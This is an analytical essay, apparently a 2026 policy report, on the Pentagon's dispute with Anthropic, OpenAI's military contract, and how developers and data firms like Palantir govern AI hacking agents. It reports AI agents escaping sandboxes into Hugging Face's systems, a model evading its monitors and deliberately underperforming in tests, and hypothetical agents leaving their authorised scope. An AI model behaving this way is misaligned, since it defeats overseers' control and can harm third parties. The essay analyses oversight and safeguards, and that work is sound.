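The Pentagon also had two complaints about Anthropic's conduct as a supplier. First, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation to a contractor. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Second, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans.

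The Pentagon's best practical complaint is about the phone call, because nobody should have to call a supplier during an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

Anthropic refused the ultimatum. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

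### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
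| Ruling | Struck down the designation on 27 August | Upheld the designation 2-1 on 25 September |
| Free speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company didn't meet the law's definition of a risk. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo, which Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, which makes it hard to believe that he considered Anthropic a saboteur.

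The government also changed its argument during the case. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had presented evidence that it couldn't do either, he wrote only about the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes.

That risk is harder to dismiss. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before use, which should reveal an ordinary refusal. But the tests might miss a rare or concealed behaviour, as OpenAI's experiment with deliberate underperformance suggests. However, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so this risk doesn't justify singling out Anthropic.

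The appeals court read FASCSA much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates a model's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the law covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could build its contract terms into the model.

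The majority noted that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, its two exceptions have never affected a government mission. These statements can both be true because the known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which ran into the ordinary safeguards on the public version of Claude.

Katsas's definition of manipulation is too broad to be useful, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress had meant the law for dangers such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its restrictions.

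The courts also weighed the practical harm differently. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, it called this a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict. But the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Lin pointed out in March that it "could just stop using Claude". Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help with the move.

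On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the ruling stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so far that it "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

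The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work unless the court changes its decision. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business by blocking both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all dealings with the company.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

The contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", a phrase that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless says it has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

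Most of the published clauses in OpenAI's contract restate existing law. For example, the contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause adds no requirement of its own. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published excerpt gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it has no general provision tying the contract to current law.

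After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a firmer clause on 2 March. It bans the intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. Because the ban covers only intentional use, it may not cover information about Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else. The Decoder considers the phrase "all lawful purposes" the weak point of the agreement.

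OpenAI relies more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work. The company says this lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

| | Anthropic's terms in January 2026 | OpenAI's terms from February 2026 |
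|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many military uses, with two bans that don't depend on the law | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to the law |
| Can the developer see a use? | Not directly | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Can it stop a use? | Not once the model is in place | Yes, through safeguards it runs in the cloud |
| Safeguards removed | Real-time blocking, and many usage restrictions | OpenAI says it keeps its main safeguards |

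OpenAI therefore has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a model would stop working at a critical moment, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI not to block a lawful use because OpenAI agreed to allow all of them. If so, its objection to Anthropic was much more about who sets the limits than about the security of the software.

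Hegseth's January order covers all suppliers, so Google and xAI face the same "any lawful use" rule in any AI contract they sign with the Pentagon. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, which suggests those vendors accept the rule, though they may have kept technical safeguards as OpenAI did. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes "all lawful use", now the Pentagon's standard, as highly unusual contract language.

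### What these terms mean for hacking

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon expressly allowed offensive cyber operations, and the two sides never disagreed about them. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed "cyber operations" among the work the company was proud to have supported.

OpenAI's published clauses don't mention hacking. An intrusion that American law authorises would count as a lawful purpose, so the Pentagon seems to have permission. Its requests might still be refused, because OpenAI's ordinary filters block the development of chained exploits. The company keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards it uses for the Pentagon, and whether it has loosened them for military hackers probably matters more than anything in the published text.

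The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new contract. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations but isn't an intelligence agency.

Neither company's red lines cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by itself. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare applies only to lethal uses, and few intrusions are lethal. OpenAI's clause refers to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons that exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. OpenAI's contract also bans the model from making high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval, but this too applies only where an existing rule requires that approval.

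These gaps matter because hacking is one of the few military tasks that current models can already carry out from start to finish.

### What is known about offensive use

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The report did not establish how the agency was using the model. Most other organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems, and CPO Magazine writes that the NSA is believed to have done the same.

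The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The article says only that Mythos "could" be used to break into networks in China and Iran, although its headline names both countries as targets. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

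*NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Tom's Hardware) says the claim rests on anonymous "people familiar with the arrangement". The claim is plausible because Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed such work and the model is very good at it. But nobody has publicly tied Mythos to a particular intrusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it finds flaws for human hackers to use or carries out attacks itself.

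If the engineers do help with operations, Anthropic is in an awkward position, because Amodei has written that no private company should be involved in operational decisions. An engineer who tunes a model for a particular target wouldn't be choosing the target, but would be close to the operation.

Cyber Command is more open about its plans. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command received dedicated money for AI for the first time in 2026 and is using some of it to test commercial models. Its first AI officer, Novotny, is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. He is also building systems that let operators switch between models, including foreign ones. Being able to switch easily makes the command less vulnerable to any one developer's refusal.

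These reports cover only American agencies. They don't establish whether allies use the models in the same way, though Britain at least has its own force for offensive cyber operations.

### An intrusion into a foreign network

Suppose an American agency wants to read the email of a foreign weapons programme. It asks a model to map the programme's network, find an unknown flaw in the mail server and write an exploit for it. American law authorises the operation, but the network's owner has not agreed to it.

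Anthropic's January policy would allow this job because the target is foreign and no one would be killed. OpenAI's terms would also allow it if they covered the agency, though the filters might block it. What should happen if a developer thinks the job is unsafe?

One answer is that the law and elected officials should set the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the think tank's brief supporting the government. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. In the email case, the agency knows why the weapons programme matters and what might happen if it does nothing, while the developer's staff probably know neither. The public also can't vote out Anthropic's board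 the way it can a president.

The strongest objection is that legal authority covers the operation but not how the model behaves during it. An official can approve an attack on one mail server, but the agent might find a password there and use it to break into the systems of a hospital that uses the same hosting company. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they moved from a test environment into Hugging Face's systems. The developer has usually seen more of these failures than the agency has. Secrecy makes the problem worse because voters can't hold officials responsible for an operation they never hear about.

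The other answer is that a developer may refuse uses it thinks unsafe, because it knows how its model fails and companies are normally free to turn down work. Amodei applies this only to broad areas of use and leaves decisions about individual operations to the military. On that view, Anthropic could refuse to let Claude carry out intrusions unsupervised, but it couldn't approve an attack on one country's mail server and reject an attack on another's.

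The best objection to this is that "unsafe" can mean almost anything, and the people who interpret it are unelected. Anthropic's exceptions show the difficulty. It kept Claude out of autonomous weapons because the model was unreliable, a technical judgement that a developer is well placed to make. Its objection to mass surveillance is about rights, and many people who know nothing about AI have an equally good claim to decide that. The problem is most serious when one company is far ahead. In April 2026, a refusal by Anthropic would have denied the government capabilities that no other public model could match. Once other models catch up, a refusal takes less power away from elected officials, but it also prevents less harm.

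A developer's right to refuse is easier to defend if the developer exercises it before signing a contract. The agency then knows what it is buying and can go elsewhere, and no operation depends on a model that might stop working partway through. The government should be equally free to reject the terms, but it can do so without labeling the developer a security threat.

For the email case, the contract could confine the model to named networks and require an officer to approve each exploit before the model uses it on a real target. The developer would share what it knows about how often the model exceeds such limits, and officials would still choose the target. Requiring approval would slow the operation, though perhaps not by much. In one example from the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, human approval took minutes, while Claude's work took hours.

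## How research-led developers and deployment-led data firms differ

A research-led developer tests a model's abilities and safeguards, then uses the results to decide whether to release it. A deployment-led firm puts a system into use early and manages the risk with permissions, logs and corrections at the customer's site. OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly research-led, while data-analytics firms such as Palantir are mostly deployment-led.

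These approaches are two ends of a scale, and OpenAI is close to the research-led end. It delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, but it also relies on learning from use. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards "with each successive launch" since February 2026. It released Astra expecting the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, and planned to adjust them afterwards. It also uses records of past use in testing. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

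Palantir also gives customers tools for testing an AI application before they deploy it. Those tests can show whether the application does its job reliably, but they aren't designed to test whether the underlying model could break into a browser.

### What Palantir builds

Palantir's software brings an organisation's scattered data together and lets staff act on it. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor, and agencies have used the software for counter-terrorism abroad, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir's original product, Gotham, maps links between people, places and events for defence and intelligence agencies. Foundry does similar work for companies and civilian agencies, as the unofficial handbook *Platform Guide* explains. A newer layer called AIP connects language models to this data, so customers can build agents that read it and take actions.

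The best-known military example is Maven Smart System, which armed forces use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reports that the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt the system. Published accounts of Maven describe analysis and targeting, not breaking into networks. Outsiders can't tell whether intelligence customers use Palantir's platforms for hacking, because the company says its contracts limit what it can disclose.

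Palantir doesn't train frontier models. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) notes that Palantir increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI, even though it depends on their models.

Palantir's partnership with Anthropic shows how extensive that dependence can be. Palantir's platform was one of the ways the Pentagon got access to Claude, and Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Palantir faced having to remove those prompts and workflows. A week later, its chief executive, Alex Karp, said Palantir would probably integrate other models, as Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon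 Spat* (2026) reports. The partnership has survived in some form, and in October Palantir was still adding new Claude models for some US government customers, according to its *Announcements* (2026).

### Other firms' models inside AIP

In November, Palantir's list of supported models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though not every customer can use every model. Customers can also connect their own models. Palantir runs some open models itself and can install them on government systems with no outside connection, as NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes. On those systems, the model's maker can neither see how the model is used nor withdraw it.

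Closed models run on their provider's servers or a cloud company's, but Palantir gets guarantees that the provider won't store prompts or answers and that its staff can't read them (Palantir's *AIP security and privacy*). This benefits security teams, because nobody can steal a list of their unpatched flaws from a developer that never stored it.

Guaranteeing customers zero data retention removes one of the developer's best defences, the ability to spot patterns across requests. Anthropic used it to catch the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which many requests had looked legitimate one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems assess each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention. An attacker who splits up an operation would therefore be much harder to notice.

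Anthropic initially put monitoring ahead of privacy. It kept data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, and its rules for these models "follow the model" onto other companies' platforms. On Palantir's community forum, a customer posting as PellaML asked whether this requirement was keeping Fable 5 out of AIP. The reply said that every model in AIP has zero data retention, but didn't mention Fable.

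No version of Fable was on Palantir's list in November. Data retention was probably the main obstacle at first, but it may not be the only one, since Anthropic had temporarily offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 in September. If retention does explain Fable's absence, Palantir's customers got a model that OpenAI rates Critical for hacking, but not one with unusually strict cyber filters, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous either model was.

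Databricks, which runs a data and AI platform for businesses, took a different view of retention and endorsed Anthropic's requirement. Its security chief, Fermin Serna, said in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* that the company "strongly" supported bringing such safeguards to the industry. Anthropic published the endorsement itself, so it is partly publicity, but it suggests that a data firm can accept some monitoring by the model's developer.

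Palantir also has a commercial reason to keep developers away from customers' data, because its platform becomes more attractive as customers worry more about developers taking their knowledge. In July, Karp argued that frontier developers were quietly extracting their clients' proprietary knowledge while charging high prices, and Palantir told companies in a nine-point statement on "AI sovereignty" that "data retention is your treasure" (Fortune (2026)).

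OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to monitor for misuse without holding customers' data. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage that only the customer can decrypt. Automated checks analyze related interactions together, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share more, for instance to appeal a restriction. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

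This should help when an employee or an intruder misuses an organisation's account, because the organisation will want to investigate. If the organisation itself is the attacker, it has an incentive to say the activity was authorised, and the developer can't inspect the content to verify this.

### Permissions, approvals and logs

AIP's controls are much more detailed than a developer's usage policy, because they apply to particular people, data and actions. For example, customers can attach markings to sensitive data, so that only staff cleared for a marking can open it. In October, Palantir introduced a feature that lets an administrator list the markings that a language model may work with.

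Suppose the list contains markings A and B. An analyst cleared only for A can use the model normally, but one cleared for A and C can't use it until she switches to a restricted session without C. AIP checks everything her session could open, not just the data in her prompt. An agent working for her runs under the same session, so it can't start with permitted data and then fetch data marked C.

Customers can also set up checkpoints, where a person has to review an AI suggestion and justify accepting it. Audit logs record each interaction. If a new version of a model causes trouble, the customer can go back to the previous one. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* presents these features as the way the company puts its responsible AI principles into practice.

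Most safeguards at deployment-led data firms depend on how the customer sets them up. One customer might require approval for every exploit an agent wants to run, while another requires none. Approval can also become a formality. If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a proper review takes two minutes, one person would spend almost seven hours a day approving them. A customer can detect this problem by tracking how long reviewers spend on each action and how often they reject one.

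OpenAI has moved towards the same kind of control. When its monitor pauses Astra for a possibly unauthorised action, the ChatGPT or Codex user may be asked to review the action before the model continues. But the user may not know whether the action is allowed, whereas a Palantir customer can route the question to the person responsible for the system.

### Palantir's rules and its missing capability policy

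Palantir's (2026) standard terms of service require customers to obey the law and make them solely responsible for doing so. Customers must also follow a separate list of use restrictions. The security clauses in the main terms mostly protect Palantir. They forbid customers from breaking into its service, sending harmful code through it, or running penetration tests on it without permission. Palantir can suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the law, but customers are responsible for monitoring activity on their accounts.

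In a March letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) describes legal duties as "the floor" for its assessments and says it regularly turns down work that conflicts with its values. It also admits that customers can always misuse software. The letter names no rejected project, so readers can't judge how strict the assessments are.

Palantir does not appear to have published any policy on dangerous model capabilities. In its principles, it tells customers to focus on the whole system rather than individual tools, and to avoid using AI for problems that "should not be solved". In an older submission on military AI, it also recommended examining a system's purpose as well as its technology. Neither document sets a level of hacking ability at which a model would need stronger protection.

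The omission is understandable, since Palantir can't retrain other companies' models and the developers already test them. But Palantir chooses which models to offer. When it added GLM-5.3 in October, it told customers in an announcement that the model was designed for complex software engineering and long agent tasks, but didn't mention its hacking ability or safeguards. Palantir may consider both privately.

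DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI applications, makes model developers' rules harder to miss. Its *AI Policy* lists the terms of each outside model and binds users to them as though they were dealing directly with the developer. Security teams can then see which rules apply, but this doesn't help if the developer has no adequate cyber policy.

Palantir is sceptical of suppliers who keep their distance from difficult government work. Its letter argues that "the answer is not to flee from complex problems", and it rejects making its support for democratic institutions depend on politics. Palantir also has its own interests at stake. Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon "a direct operational threat" to the company. But Karp accepts some limits, and said in a March interview that he was "totally in favor" of terms of engagement for domestic uses of AI.

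### Who judges the risk, and when

The table compares the two approaches in their usual form. Individual contracts can differ.

| | Research-led developer | Deployment-led data firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | The developer's safety staff and leaders | Mostly the customer, with the firm's tools |
| When | Mainly before release | Mainly during use |
| On what evidence | Tests of hacking ability, jailbreaks and the model's behaviour | The customer's own tests, approvals and logs |
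| What they can reverse | The developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model | The customer can remove permissions or return to an earlier version |
| Who is accountable | The developer for its safeguards, the customer for its use | Mostly the customer |
| What outsiders can see | System cards, threat reports and some independent tests | Product documentation and general principles |

Data firms disclose less to outsiders than research-led developers do, and the gap is larger than it needs to be. OpenAI publishes unflattering results, such as its finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Palantir's contracts may prevent it from naming a customer or an operation, but it could still publish how often customers turn approvals off, or how many customers it has suspended.

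### A ministry's network agent

A ministry wants an AI agent that searches the ministry's network for flaws and proves which ones an attacker could exploit. The agent could do the same to any other network it can reach.

Suppose the ministry goes to OpenAI. The company blocks most exploit writing for ordinary users but accepts government bodies for vetted access, as Gold reported, so the ministry applies for Daybreak Red. OpenAI checks who is applying and what they plan to do. These checks would probably stop a criminal posing as the ministry, and OpenAI's monitor might stop the agent if it departs from its task.

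After approval, an official gives the agent the address of a foreign company's mail server and says it belongs to the ministry. OpenAI doesn't have a list of the ministry's machines to check the address against. The agent might notice the company's name on the login page and stop, but a model with permission to attack systems may not treat the name as a reason to refuse.

Suppose the ministry builds the agent on Palantir's platform instead. Staff load an inventory of the ministry's machines, and the agent can propose scans only of machines on that list. The head of security must approve an exploit before the agent runs it. If the same official enters the foreign address, the platform rejects it and records the attempt. A developer's filter can't do this because only the ministry knows which machines belong to it.

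The inventory doesn't prevent an attack on the foreign company if the ministry's leadership decides to carry one out. Someone adds the mail server to the inventory, the head of security approves the exploit, and the platform runs it. Palantir could suspend the ministry if it found out and believed the attack was illegal, but the ministry monitors its own accounts, and its country's law may allow the attack.

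The ministry would also have to change Palantir's standard contract. Sending an exploit through Palantir's service could break its ban on harmful code, even if the target belongs to the ministry. The agent would also need Palantir's permission to test any part of the network that Palantir runs. An order form can override the standard terms, so both problems are easy to fix if someone notices them.

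### Why the site needs the developer's test results

The inventory works only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that can run commands might contact a machine directly instead of going through the platform. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July, and Astra later broke almost half of the targets in Sandbox Bench. The ministry's barriers might contain a weaker model but not Astra.

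A purely deployment-led approach has a serious gap, because the strength of a site's controls depends partly on the model's general ability, which the operator usually hasn't measured. Platforms that make it easy to switch models worsen the problem, because an administrator can replace the model the ministry tested with a much more capable one by changing a setting.

Customers who can choose among models can also get around a developer's refusals. If the ministry used Astra through Palantir, it would probably get the standard safeguards, since Daybreak access doesn't normally extend to products built for other customers. The agent could then find and explain many flaws but rarely prove them. The ministry could instead connect its own open model, or switch to Kimi K3 if Palantir offered it there. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked no offensive work in government tests.

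The ministry would lose some ability by switching to Kimi K3, which was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits in July. OpenAI's safeguards would therefore still keep the most dangerous capability out of the agent, even though Palantir's platform made it easy to avoid those safeguards for simpler work.

### What testing before release can't show

A developer's tests can't cover every setting where customers will use a model, and no simulated network exactly matches the ministry's. The ministry would also give the model its own instructions, tools and data, and OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in that such changes can greatly affect how a model behaves.

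Real use also reveals rare failures that a test would probably miss. Suppose the agent leaves its authorised scope in one of every 1,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks would show no problem about 90% of the time. At 200 tasks a day, the ministry would see its first case after about five days on average, if somebody read the logs.

That is the best argument for learning through use, but the ministry would discover the problem when its agent tried to enter someone else's system. Rolling back to an earlier model would prevent the next attempt, but it would not undo the intrusion or recover stolen data. Learning through use is much safer when failures are small and visible, such as a poorly written summary, than when a single failure can spread to other organisations.

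The ministry can reduce this drawback by testing the agent at its own site before the agent goes live. It could run the agent on a copy of its network with a tempting decoy just outside the authorised scope, as OpenAI did in its honeypot tests, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Palantir's evaluation tools could help organise these tests, but the ministry would still need security experts to design them.

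Palantir's separation of customers makes it harder to learn from failures. The company describes each customer's installation as legally, technically and operationally distinct, which is reassuring to anyone worried about governments pooling personal data. But if AI agents at ten ministries make the same dangerous mistake, each ministry may see only its own case. A developer that can monitor all ten is more likely to notice the pattern and retrain the model.

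Palantir's willingness to work with such customers is still defensible. Intelligence agencies will use AI with or without a cautious supplier's help, and an operation with permissions and a permanent log is better than one run from an unmonitored laptop. However, a log restrains the ministry only if someone outside its chain of command reads it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows, So Does the Need* recommends that Palantir monitor how customers use its products, build in technical limits on prohibited uses, and disclose high-risk contracts. Disclosure will often be impossible for secret work, but an inspector with a security clearance could read the logs.

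Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its safety policy. It expects the danger of sabotage by misaligned models to arise first inside AI companies, and says the danger may later extend to systems used in government. Its risk reports are meant to cover what its models can do, how they behave and how well it monitors them. As more of the models' work moves to places where Anthropic can't see it, the reports will have to rely more on what customers choose to share.

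### How contracts divide responsibility

If the ministry's agent breaks into a hospital by mistake, the developer may have contributed by training a model that ignored its limits, the data firm by leaving a gap in its platform's barriers, and the ministry by approving too much without checking.

The contracts place most of the responsibility on the customer. Anthropic's rules apply even to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out. Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to decide whether the model's output suits their purpose and where a person should review it. Palantir accepts no responsibility for outside services or for what customers do based on its software. If someone sues Palantir over a customer's illegal use, the customer must cover Palantir's losses.

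Suppose the ministry pays Palantir $5 million a year and the hospital loses $20 million. If the ministry broke the law or the terms, it would have to pay for Palantir's legal defence and any damages awarded against Palantir, without the usual limit on liability. If a fault in the platform let the agent escape, the ministry could claim against Palantir, but the standard terms would normally cap the claim at one year's fees ($5 million) and exclude indirect losses. The hospital isn't a party to any of these contracts, so it would have to sue under ordinary law and work out which of the three was at fault. A large government customer could probably negotiate better terms.

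It makes sense for the ministry to answer for the targets it chooses, but much less sense for it to bear the whole risk of a model escaping its controls, because the developer knows most about that risk and the data firm built the controls. A liability rule that held each company responsible for its own part would give both a stronger reason to prevent such failures. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would do this for developers.

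The EU AI Act offers a partial model for sharing information. Article 25(4) requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. DataRobot describes itself as a component supplier under this article. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover an intelligence agency's hacking agent, but the agency could still ask for the same terms.

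For the ministry's agent, the developer could agree to share its test results on escapes and unauthorised actions before each new version goes live. Palantir could require two officials from different departments to approve any change to the target list. Most importantly, the contract should name one person who receives every warning, whether from the developer's monitor or the platform's log, and who can stop the agent immediately. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and let the test continue, even though they all worked for the same company. With three organisations involved, it would be even easier for each to assume that another was handling a warning.
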